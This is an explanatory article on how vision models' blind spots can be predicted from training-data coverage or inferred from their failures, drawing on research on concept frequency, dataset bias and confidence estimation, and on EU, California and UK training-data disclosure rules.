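# Inferring and predicting the blind spots of vision models from their training data and their behaviour

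## Blind spots, training-data coverage and provenance

Vision models learn from example images to name, find or describe what a picture contains, and they tend to fail on objects and conditions that were rare among those examples. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on daytime photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras to decide whether an animal was present, so that empty frames could be discarded. The model's F1 score (a figure between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms) dropped from 0.71 by day to 0.07 at night.

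Here, a condition is a property of how the camera captured a scene, as distinct from what is in it. Darkness, fog, viewpoint and camera type are all conditions, and several can change at once. Most night pictures from these forest cameras are greyscale infrared, while the day pictures are in colour, so nightfall changes the kind of image as well as the light. A slice is a subset of test images that share an object, an attribute or a condition, such as all the night images, or all the night images of deer. Slices matter because an overall average can hide poor accuracy on one of them. If one test image in ten was taken at night, a model that is right on 95% of day images and 50% of night images still scores 90.5% overall.

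A blind spot is a describable kind of input on which a model fails far more often than on its other inputs. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, put this formally. Let f be the model, D a set of labelled images and p a measure of performance, such as recall (the share of pictures with an object in which the model finds it). A subset Ψ of D is a blind spot if a person can say what its images have in common, and if

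p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ),

which means that performance on the subset is far below performance on everything outside it. The first requirement does real work. A random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%, but it may have no description that would tell anyone which future images to worry about. Nor is it enough that the failures happen to share a description. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the wrong tenth would suggest, falsely, that the model always fails on zebras with people.

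Training-data coverage is how much of the range of objects and conditions a model will encounter appears in its training data, and in what amounts. The animal detector's coverage of the night looks like zero if only the last stage of its training is counted. Hashemi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, and then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the forest pictures. Any dark photographs in ImageNet are therefore part of the detector's training curriculum, which is everything that went into its training and in what order, including pretraining data, fine-tuning data, synthetic images and altered copies of images. Provenance is the record of the origins of a model's training data and of any models it was built from. A project that downloads a finished detector may get no provenance with it, and then it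 cannot look up whether the training data lacked night images.

Despite its name, the animal detector is an image classifier, which assigns each whole picture to one of a fixed list of classes, in this case "animal" and "empty". An object detector also locates each object, usually by drawing a box around it, as driving software does with cars and pedestrians. CLIP is a family of models that learn to match pictures with text from pairs of images and captions. A CLIP model turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists align, so a user can sort photographs into day and night by comparing each one with a phrase for day and a phrase for night. This use is called zero-shot because the model does it without training examples for that task. Hashemi and colleagues sorted their forest pictures this way and found 95% of the night images. A vision-language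 model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can show it a frame and ask what animal is in it.

What an outsider can learn about any of these models depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its training data or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights and internal computations, including the ability to fine-tune the model. It places training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access, together with documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. White-box access therefore need not include any training images, and it does not directly settle questions about the training data.

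Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least black-box access. With it, the company does not have to share its code and data, and whatever the auditor observes is definitely the system's behaviour. Cen and Alur concede that this access reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues are more critical of it, because the results depend entirely on which inputs the evaluator thinks to try, and test data can reinforce a bias in the training data instead of exposing it. For example, an auditor who tests the animal detector only on daytime pictures will find nothing wrong with it.

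### From data to failures, and from failures to data

Someone who knows a model's training data can use it to predict blind spots. If the fine-tuning data contain no night images, the model will probably do badly at night, because night images look very different from day images. A few hundred night photographs are enough to check this prediction. Someone who has only the model can try to infer gaps in the training data from its failures. If it fails at night, its developer may have had few night images. Buyers and outside testers are usually in this position. Hashemi and colleagues describe it as typical of formal test and evaluation, where the evaluators get a test set but no knowledge of the training data.

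Inferring a property of the training data from a model's errors is harder than predicting the errors from the data. Training can be written as a function, f = A(T, c), where T is the training data, c stands for every other choice (the network's design, the length of training, the random starting point) and f is the finished model. Forward reasoning starts from T and c and estimates where f will fail. One can check the estimate by running A and testing f. Backward reasoning starts from the errors of f on a limited number of test images and tries to recover a property of T. There is no equivalent procedure for this, because many different combinations of T and c lead to the same errors.

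Several different training sets could produce an animal detector that fails at night. The set could have no night images, or it could have thousands that a careless annotator marked as empty. Its night images could all come from cameras with a white flash, when the forest cameras use infrared. Or almost all of its night images could contain an animal, in which case the model might learn to rely on the darkness of the frame instead of the animal itself. The failure may also have nothing to do with the training data. An infrared frame can be too noisy for anyone to make out the animal, and the software that shrinks images before they reach the model can erase a small animal.

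Plumb and colleagues wanted models with known blind spots so that they could test methods for finding them. They generated simple images of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and trained networks to tell whether a square was present. In 50 set-ups, they left all images of a given kind out of the training data, such as orange striped squares next to text on a speckled background. This never created the intended blind spots, as the networks did not do significantly worse on the missing kind of image. Keeping those images but mislabelling all of them created the blind spots in all 50 set-ups. Flipping each label with a probability of 50% did so in 36 set-ups, and with a probability of 30% in only 5.

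Anyone who had inferred missing data from those blind spots would have been wrong every time, since the images were there with the wrong labels. The experiment also gives reason for caution when predicting failures from training data, because a gap in coverage did not cause one. But these are toy images. Each blind spot was a combination of five to seven features that appeared separately elsewhere in the training data, so a network that could recognise squares in general probably had little trouble with one more combination. A greyscale infrared photograph has much less in common with a colour photograph taken at noon. If this explanation is right, a gap does the most damage when the missing images are unlike all those that remain, which a count of images per category does not measure.

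Bayes' rule shows what the backward inference needs. The forward question concerns P(failure | gap), the probability that a model fails on a kind of image given that its training data lacked it. The backward question concerns

P(gap | failure) = P(failure | gap) P(gap) / [P(failure | gap) P(gap) + P(failure | no gap) P(no gap)].

Inferring a gap in the training data from a model's failure also requires knowing how common such gaps are and how often models fail without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a third of all animal detectors lack night images in their training data, that 80% of those detectors fail at night, and that 30% of the others fail at night for some other reason. Although detectors trained without night images usually fail at night in this example, a detector that fails at night has only a 57% chance of having lacked them.

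Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Black-box queries alone can provide enough evidence to reject the presumption that a detector does as well at night as by day. To reject the presumption that at least a tenth of its training images show the night, the auditor must also know how detectors trained on at least that share of night images behave. The auditor can't learn this from the audited model.

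### The "name that dataset" experiments

Backward reasoning depends on large image collections differing from one another. The idea that a dataset has a recognisable signature goes back to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets then in common use and trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. On new images, its best version was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from differences in subject, since one dataset collected street scenes and another single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the datasets, and the classifier still named the correct source for 61% of them, against 20% by chance. The datasets differed even in their cars, since Caltech-101 mostly had side views, for instance, and ImageNet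 had many racing cars.

The differences between datasets hurt performance. When Torralba and Efros trained models to pick out pictures with cars, average precision (a summary of how well a model ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones) was 53.4% on test images from the model's own dataset and 27.5% on images from the others. They suspected four causes: which pictures the collectors select, how photographers frame an object, how annotators apply the labels, and which images a dataset uses as examples of "not a car". Only some of these involve missing pictures. Performance did not always drop on other datasets. A model that learned "person" from ImageNet averaged 33.9% on the other datasets and only 20.7% on ImageNet's own test images, because two of the other datasets were very easy. A low score can therefore reflect hard test images as much as poor training data.

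Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of guessing which dataset an image came from, after a decade of efforts to build broader collections. They used web-scale datasets of the kind developers use for pretraining, taking a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (image and text pairs from a web crawl). A small neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. With six datasets, it identified 69.2%, against 16.7% by chance. Twenty researchers with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4% on the three-way task, though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. When Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single dataset as a control, the network did no better than chance on new images.

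To find out what the network had picked up on, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, reduced the images to one kind of information at a time and ran the test again. Accuracy was 48.5% with only the average colour of each picture, partly because YFCC's pictures are much darker than those of the other two datasets. It was 63.8% with one-sentence captions from a vision-language model and 73.2% with bare outlines of the objects. They also trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a classifier traced the generated pictures to the right dataset 77.6% of the time. A model's output can therefore contain evidence of its training data, which is encouraging for backward reasoning. However, the animal detector outputs only one of two words, which gives much less information than the whole pictures an image generator produces.

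Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that much of dataset classifiers' accuracy has nothing to do with what the images show. The datasets store images at different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. They gave trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and one classifier assigned 808 of them to DataComp. They also had an algorithm sort real images into three groups by content, without dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the images, compared with 33.3% by chance.

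The textures are good evidence that image size matters a great deal. The 47% probably understates the differences in content, though, because an algorithm of this kind splits the images along whatever divides them most, perhaps people from products. That split need not match the borders between datasets, even if each dataset has a different proportion of people to products. Captions carry hardly any trace of image size, yet the captions of Zeng and colleagues still predicted the source dataset well above chance. The objection is still a problem for backward reasoning, because a signature based on image size can identify a dataset without showing how many of its pictures were taken at night.

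## Predicting performance from how often something appears in the training data

The simplest way to predict blind spots from training data is to count how often each concept appears in it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how these counts relate to performance in models trained on image and caption pairs from the web. Each tenfold increase in the number of examples of a concept went with a roughly constant gain in performance on it. They conclude that CLIP does well on "zero-shot" tests largely because its pretraining data already contained the concepts being tested.

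### How to count a concept

To decide what to count, Udandarao and colleagues compiled a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 existing test tasks. Seventeen are classification tasks, and their concepts are the class names, which are mostly objects such as goldfish but also include actions such as brushing teeth and places such as an abbey. In the other ten tasks, a model matches pictures with captions or generates pictures from text, and the concepts are the nouns in the captions and prompts.

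They then looked for each concept in five pretraining datasets: CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M (the numbers are millions of image-caption pairs) and LAION-Aesthetics. They indexed the captions by the dictionary form of each word, and counted a two-word concept as present if a caption contained both words. For the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures with concepts from a given list, and accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7. They set this strict threshold to keep out false matches, though it misses some true ones. A concept's frequency is the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image match it.

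The intersection matters because many captions don't describe their images. In 36% of YFCC-15M's pairs, the caption and the image shared no concept, compared with 5% in LAION-400M. A manual check of 200 pairs from each dataset gave similar figures, 40.5% and 7%.

### The log-linear trend

Udandarao and colleagues compared these frequencies with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of four of the CLIP models on concepts of each frequency. ResNet-50 and the ViTs are network designs, and ViT-L/14 has almost three times as many weights as ViT-B/32.

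| Training data | Network | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M | ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | 47.4 | 46.4 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

From the second column of figures onwards, each column represents frequencies ten times higher than the one before, and accuracy rises by 4 to 14 points each time, so a straight line is only an approximation. Udandarao and colleagues also found the trend when they counted from captions alone or from images alone, when they reworded the text prompts, and when the task was to match pictures with captions. It held for image generators too. In one check, six volunteers judged whether Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures looked like the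 right person, and the scores rose with the logarithm of how often each name occurred in the training captions.

The correlations between performance and log frequency were statistically significant across the CLIP models. But each point on these plots is an average over a group of concepts. Averaging hides differences between individual concepts, so the correlation can be strong across group averages even if it is weak across individual concepts.

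The counts have some problems at both ends of the range. The LAION-400M models did slightly better on concepts with no examples than on concepts with one to ten. The strict tagging most likely missed some examples, so a count of zero does not prove that the training data contained none. Above 10,000 examples, accuracy dips for some models. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the cause is ambiguous words such as "watch" and "bear", and broad ones such as "dog", which covers many breeds that are tested separately.

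### Near-copies of the test images

Models may do well on common concepts simply because a dataset with more pictures of goldfish, for example, is more likely to contain one that closely resembles a goldfish picture in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had already found that CLIP's performance correlates with the similarity between its training and test images, and Udandarao and colleagues used their method to control for this. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, removed the 50 million images most similar to test images, and examined a CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million. The model's accuracy was substantially lower, but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency.

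So frequency is more than a stand-in for near-copies. But the control ranked images by similarity to the ImageNet test images only, while the evaluation covered 17 classification tasks and two retrieval tasks, so near-copies of images from the other tests may have stayed in. The drop in accuracy is as relevant to blind spots as the surviving trend, because it suggests that similarity between training and test images matters regardless of frequency.

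A second control tested whether the trend comes from some peculiarity of the web. Models trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million computer-generated image and caption pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts, showed the same log-linear trend. That makes a web-specific explanation less likely, although the image generator presumably learned from web pictures itself. Neither control settles whether rare things are also harder to recognise.

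### From accuracy back to frequency

Write f for the number of examples of a concept in the training data. The trend is then

accuracy = a + b·log10(f),

where b is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in f, and a is the accuracy the line gives for a single example. Take an invented model with a = 10 and b = 10. A concept with 1,000 images gets 10 + 10·3 = 40%, and a concept with 100,000 images gets 10 + 10·5 = 60%. These numbers are realistic for a small dataset. In the table above, b is about 10 for the CC-3M model and about 6 for the two LAION-400M models.

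Someone who has only the model can solve the equation for the frequency:

log10(f) = (accuracy − a) / b.

If the invented model scores 50% on a concept, the line gives 10,000 images. But suppose single concepts scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in log10(f) is then 10/10 = 1, a factor of 10 either way, so the concept could easily have 1,000 images or 100,000. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about a third of concepts fall outside that range. A flatter line increases the error. With b = 6, the same scatter gives a factor of 46.

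Averaging accuracy over several concepts reduces the error. For 25 concepts with independent scatter, the standard deviation of the average accuracy is 10/√25 = 2 points, and the error in log10(f) falls to 0.2, a factor of about 1.6 in f. This estimates the group's typical frequency (its geometric mean), so it can't identify a single concept among the 25 that was missing from the training data.

The scatter is also unlikely to be independent across concepts. Twenty-five species of small brown bird are hard to tell apart for the same reason, so a model will tend to score below the line on all of them. If the scatter of any two concepts has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average is 10·√(0.2 + 0.8/25), or about 4.8 points, and the factor grows from 1.6 to 3. Adding more concepts barely reduces either number.

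An error in a does not average out. On concepts with one to ten examples, the CC-3M model in the table gets 14% and the larger LAION-400M model gets 59%. Even with the same training data, ViT-L/14 is 12 points ahead of ViT-B/32 at that frequency. Using ViT-B/32's line to infer frequency from ViT-L/14's accuracy would give an estimate about a hundred times too high. To get a and b right, an auditor would have to train comparable models on known data, as some methods of distribution inference do.

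Performance on individual items can scatter widely around the frequency trend. In *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, Guo and Wray (2026) studied a model that matches first-person kitchen videos with short descriptions such as "cut onion". They counted how often each verb, each noun and each verb-noun pair occurred in the narrations of its pretraining videos. Among pairs that had occurred, performance rose with the logarithm of the pair's frequency, but the strongest correlation they found, computed over individual pairs rather than group averages, was 0.43. At that strength, knowing how well the model does on a pair narrows the range of likely log frequencies by only about 10%. The trend is therefore useful for predicting how the model will do on rare pairs in general, but nearly useless for estimating how often it saw a particular pair such as "cut onion".

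### Guessing the gaps of a closed model

An outsider who can't see a model's training data may do better by looking at a public dataset instead. Udandarao and colleagues compared their concept counts across four of the datasets and found correlations ranging from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M), although the datasets differ greatly in size and filtering. People photograph and post some things far more than others, and any large sample of the web reflects this. Concepts that are rare in LAION-400M are therefore probably also rare in a company's secret web crawl.

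Udandarao and colleagues built a test set that can be used to check this guess. "Let It Wag!" covers 290 of the rarest concepts in their counts, with a median of about 98 examples each. Many are birds, such as the Cassin's finch, or particular aircraft, such as the Airbus A310, but the set also includes eggnog and the letter opener. The researchers collected 130,000 images from Flickr and two search engines, used only pictures from after January 2023 to limit overlap with pretraining data, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested scored between 12 and 37 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

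| Training data | Public? | Network | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-12M | yes | ViT-B/16 | 37.4 | 11.5 |
| LAION-400M | yes | ViT-L/14 | 72.7 | 46.6 |
| DataComp | yes | ViT-L/14 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
| LAION-2B | yes | ViT-B/32 | 66.6 | 41.8 |
| LAION-2B | yes | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI's WIT | no | ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| Google's WebLI | no | ViT-L/16 | 82.1 | 61.5 |

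OpenAI's CLIP does about as badly on these concepts as the LAION-400M model with the same network. Nobody outside OpenAI could count its training images, but a list of concepts that are rare in public data predicted where it would be weak. This supports the guess fairly well, and better than the correlations do, since those can be high just because the most common things are common everywhere. However, the scores also depend on network size. In the two LAION-2B rows, the data is the same but the largest network scores 22 points higher than the smallest, so a closed model with a high score may simply be big.

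The guess is only reliable if the closed model was trained on an ordinary sample of the web. A developer can change that mix by licensing a collection of bird photographs, generating synthetic images of rare things, or showing the model rare images more often than common ones. A model built for a narrow task may have learned little from web data. For example, the number of foxes in LAION is almost no help in predicting how well a detector fine-tuned on forest-camera pictures will recognise them. The guess is also limited to concepts that someone has counted, and most of the 4,029 concepts are objects, actions and places.

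### Conditions that captions leave out

Conditions such as darkness are harder to count, because people seldom mention them in captions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) studies this reporting bias, the tendency to leave out of a caption whatever seems obvious or irrelevant. For example, someone posting a picture from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and does not mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B for words that express position, number, negation and time. They then checked 100 hits of each kind by hand to see whether the caption described something of that kind that was visible in the picture.

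| Kind of information | Captions with a keyword (%) | Estimate after checking by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of") | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Number | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Negation | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Time ("before", "after") | 0.9 | 0.2 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of the captions. Most of the keyword hits in the table were false, such as "right of way" in a search for position. The captions also leave out nearly all the real cases, since far more than 0.1% of photographs must contain one thing to the left of another.

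A further experiment shows that such counts can change greatly even when the images stay the same. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 images under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a well-known captioned dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% a reference to time. With instructions that asked for both, the figures were 52% and 44%.

Kamath and colleagues did not count words for lighting or viewpoint, but people probably leave these out of captions too. Someone who photographs a fox under a street lamp is more likely to write "fox in our garden" than to add that the picture is dark. People do mention the night when it is the subject, as with fireworks or a city skyline. Searching captions for "night" would therefore find the skylines but miss the fox. Intersecting captions with image tags, as Udandarao and colleagues did, would also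 miss the fox, because this method counts an image only if its caption matches too. Counting night images requires examining the images themselves, for example by sorting them with CLIP, as Hashemi and colleagues did with their forest pictures.

A picture of a fox at night, with a caption that doesn't mention night, can help a CLIP model recognise foxes in the dark but teaches it nothing about the word "night". Counting how often a word appears in captions is therefore a better guide to whether a model can match that word to pictures than to whether it can recognise objects in the conditions the word describes. Kamath and colleagues tested how well models match words to pictures, by asking them to choose the right description of a picture. CLIP models scored close to chance on position (26% to 31%, against 25% for guessing) and below chance on negation. They did much better on number, which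 is also the most frequent of the four categories in the captions, though the pictures in that test came from LAION itself.

Guessing a closed model's weaknesses from public data also goes wrong for position. GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024, got 91.5% on position and 22.2% on negation, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 98.5% and 46.4%. References to position are about as rare as negations in LAION-2B, so an outsider would have expected closed models to be poor at both. The closed models' developers may have deliberately collected data about position, as the makers of the open model Molmo did by asking annotators to describe where objects were. Kamath and colleagues say it is difficult to draw inferences from the closed models' results because their training details are not public.

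### Rarity, difficulty and resampling

Rare things may be harder to recognise for reasons other than their rarity. Telling a Cassin's finch from other finches would be harder than telling a banana from a bicycle, however much data the model had. If rare concepts tend to require fine distinctions, b partly measures difficulty, and adding images of finches will help less than the line predicts. An experiment can separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty by keeping the test the same and changing only how often the model sees each thing in training.

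Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, did something close to this. They sorted the images of a large web dataset into clusters of similar pictures. The clusters were very uneven, with more than a million images in some and fewer than a thousand in others. For each pass through the data, they drew

S_i = T · c_i^α / Σ_j c_j^α

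images from cluster i, where c_i is its original size, T is the total number of images to draw, and α sets how far the sampling follows the original sizes. With α = 1, the sample has the same proportions as the dataset, and with α = 0 every cluster contributes equally. At α = 0.2, which worked best, a cluster a thousand times larger than another contributes only about four times as many images. Small clusters supply more images than they contain, so the model sees some of them several times in one pass.

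Two of their models saw the same number of images, redrawn for each pass. The one trained with ordinary proportions scored 66.2% on ImageNet and 36.2% on "Let It Wag!". The one trained with α = 0.2 scored 69.2% and 46.5%. Difficulty can't explain a gain of 10 points on the same test images, so frequency has an effect of its own. But the gap between the two tests only shrank from 30 points to 23. The remaining gap could be due to difficulty, or to models learning less from seeing one finch picture ten times than from seeing ten different ones.

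A smaller experiment by Kamath and colleagues had a similar result. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 26,000 examples and tested how well it counted objects. The model scored 54.4% when counting made up 39% of the examples, but 50.7% when counting made up about 7%, which was barely better than without fine-tuning.

Resampling helps the model but makes its errors a less reliable guide to its training data. With b = 10, an outsider would infer from the 10-point gain on rare concepts that the dataset had about eleven times as many images of them, although the dataset had not changed. The relevant frequency is how often the model sees a concept during training, including repeats, which a list of the dataset's contents does not show.

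A model can also score higher on frequent things by favouring them as answers, without recognising them any better. Guo and Wray let the true pretraining count of each description raise or lower that description's score in a version of their video model. Mean average precision in finding the description for a video rose from 32.9 to 33.7. All of the gain was on verb and noun pairs that had occurred in pretraining, and on pairs that had not, precision fell from 26.1 to 24.5. The model became no better at scoring "cut onion" above "cut tomato" or "wash onion" when the video showed someone cutting an onion. A tester who suspects that a classifier favours a common class can check how often it names that class when the picture shows something else.

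Their data also suggest that models can struggle to combine familiar parts. In finding a video from a description, mean average precision was 24.3 for verb-noun pairs (such as "cut onion") that had occurred in pretraining. It was 14.9 for pairs whose verb and noun had occurred only separately, and 15.0 when the verb or the noun had never occurred. By contrast, networks coped well with combinations missing from the training data in the toy images of Plumb and colleagues. Pairs that never occur in a large collection may be odd actions that are hard to recognise, which would exaggerate the drop. Even so, it seems unsafe to assume that a model trained on foxes by day and deer by night will recognise foxes by night. To predict failures in the dark, one should count how often each object appears in each condition, which takes far more labelling than counting night images.

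### Confidence estimates and their own coverage

If counting examples in the training data is impractical, a model's confidence might help identify its weak areas instead. The simplest measure of CLIP's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this measure is less reliable on harder tasks, where it is needed more. CLIP labelled only 35.8% of satellite pictures of land use correctly, and its confidence scored 64 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The score was 90 on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs that CLIP labels far more accurately.

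ViLU is a small network that Lafon and colleagues train on top of CLIP to predict CLIP's mistakes. Its inputs are CLIP's embeddings of the image and the chosen label, and a weighted mix of the embeddings of all the candidate labels. It learns from examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers, so it has its own training data, which may differ in coverage from CLIP's.

To test how much this coverage matters, they trained one version of ViLU on CC12M, a general web collection, and another on the combined training images of the twelve test datasets, which cover exactly the classes in the test. The average false-positive rate at the threshold that gives 95% true positives (lower is better) was 70.5% for CLIP's own confidence, 68.6% for the version trained on CC12M, and 63.1% for the version trained on the twelve datasets.

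Lafon and colleagues take this as confirmation that covering the target classes improves the estimates. Results improved on average but got worse on four of the twelve datasets, including Caltech101, where the rate rose from 48.8% to 70.8%. The targeted images also came from the same collections as the test images, so the experiment changed their similarity to the test images as well as their coverage of classes. Coverage can't be the only factor, because training a separate ViLU for each dataset, with its own fixed list of labels, beat CLIP's confidence by an average of 41 points over thirteen datasets, compared with 7 points for the combined version. A confidence estimator trained without night images may therefore miss CLIP's errors at night, even if it is good at catching them by day.

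## What can be learned about undisclosed training data from documents

An outsider who cannot see a model's training data can still read what the developer has published about it, and the EU and California now require some developers to publish a summary. These documents mostly cover where the data came from and who has rights in it. If they described the images in enough detail, they would be the easiest way to predict blind spots.

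Many developers publish very little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose about their main foundation models, giving one point for each of 100 questions on which a company disclosed enough. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and up from 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

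The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added new companies. Meta's score fell 29 points and Mistral's fell 37, but they too faced different questions from the year before. Better evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies that stopped disclosing something, as AI21 Labs did with the computing power it used for training.

Twenty of the 100 questions are about data. They cover the five largest sources of each kind (public datasets, licensed data, synthetic data and so on), the processing, the total size and the mix of languages. The question closest to capture conditions is about the mix of "domains" in the data, and a developer could answer it without mentioning light or cameras. So a high score does not mean that anyone could predict a failure at night. Two other questions are more promising. One is whether a third party has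 direct access to the data, and the other is whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. If the answer to either is yes, an outsider could count the night images.

Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports scores on. A good published score on night images could therefore be due to near-copies of the test images in the training data.

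### The EU's training-data summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Providers must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), a six-page form that covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning.

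The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much providers must disclose about each source of training data. They must name large public datasets. For content they scraped from the web, they must describe what they collected and when, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). They can give much less detail about licensed data, and need only describe other private datasets in general terms unless their use is publicly known. They report the total amount of each type of data, such as text or images, as one of three very broad ranges, and don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

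The Commission hopes that the summaries will help companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data, and help researchers judge its limitations. But it requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights, such as copyright and data protection. A photographer with a copyright claim needs to know whether a developer scraped the website that hosts her pictures, but her claim doesn't depend on how many of them she took at night.

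The notice describes no required details about lighting, region or camera type. The form has a heading for "other characteristics" of the data, where a provider could mention regions or night photographs. The list of websites also gives some indication of region, since some domain names end in a country code, but a German website can host photographs taken in Kenya.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed the five published summaries they had found by 12 January 2026, using 242 criteria for qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. In March they reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that four summaries passed and one, for Microsoft's Phi, failed. The summary for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI initiative, got top marks throughout.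 OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that such companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty to publish applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

The grades measure how well a summary meets the requirements and how useful it is to people who want to exercise their rights. A summary can get top marks without mentioning lighting. Apertus is a language model, so its summary doesn't help predict how a model will do on photographs.

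The year without enforcement ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, can now request documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A missing or inadequate summary can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, the formal requests that the Office sent to leading developers on 24 August were about their security practices. When the Office examines summaries, it will check whether providers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether a particular work was in the training data. Researchers use membership inference to try to determine that from the model itself.

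### California's list and the UK regulator's report

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data that covers twelve points. Four describe the data: its sources or owners, how it serves the system's purpose, the number of data points (a range is enough), and their types. Four concern rights and privacy: whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, and whether it includes aggregate consumer information. The last four cover how the developer cleaned or processed the data, when it was collected, when the developer first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

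This list also omits lighting, region and sensor. The collection period gives dates but not the time of day. The closest item is "types of data points", which for labelled data means the types of label. If annotators had marked every picture as day or night, a developer might have to disclose that such labels exist, but not how many pictures had each one. xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

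In the UK, the pressure comes from data protection law. On 8 October 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of a two-year review of large foundation model developers. Ten of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the image-generator company Stability AI, have improved their practices or promised to. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) explains that the ICO paused its review of xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok.

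TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO criticised developers for vague statements, such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data", and for saying little about which categories of personal data they used. Better privacy notices won't reveal much about blind spots, because they are about personal data. That excludes a picture of a fox at night, and a notice about pictures of pedestrians need not mention street lighting.

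The National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data, though they have had strong legal reasons to find out. If they still don't know this, they are unlikely to have counted specific kinds of images, such as foxes at night, and a disclosure law cannot make them publish counts they don't have.

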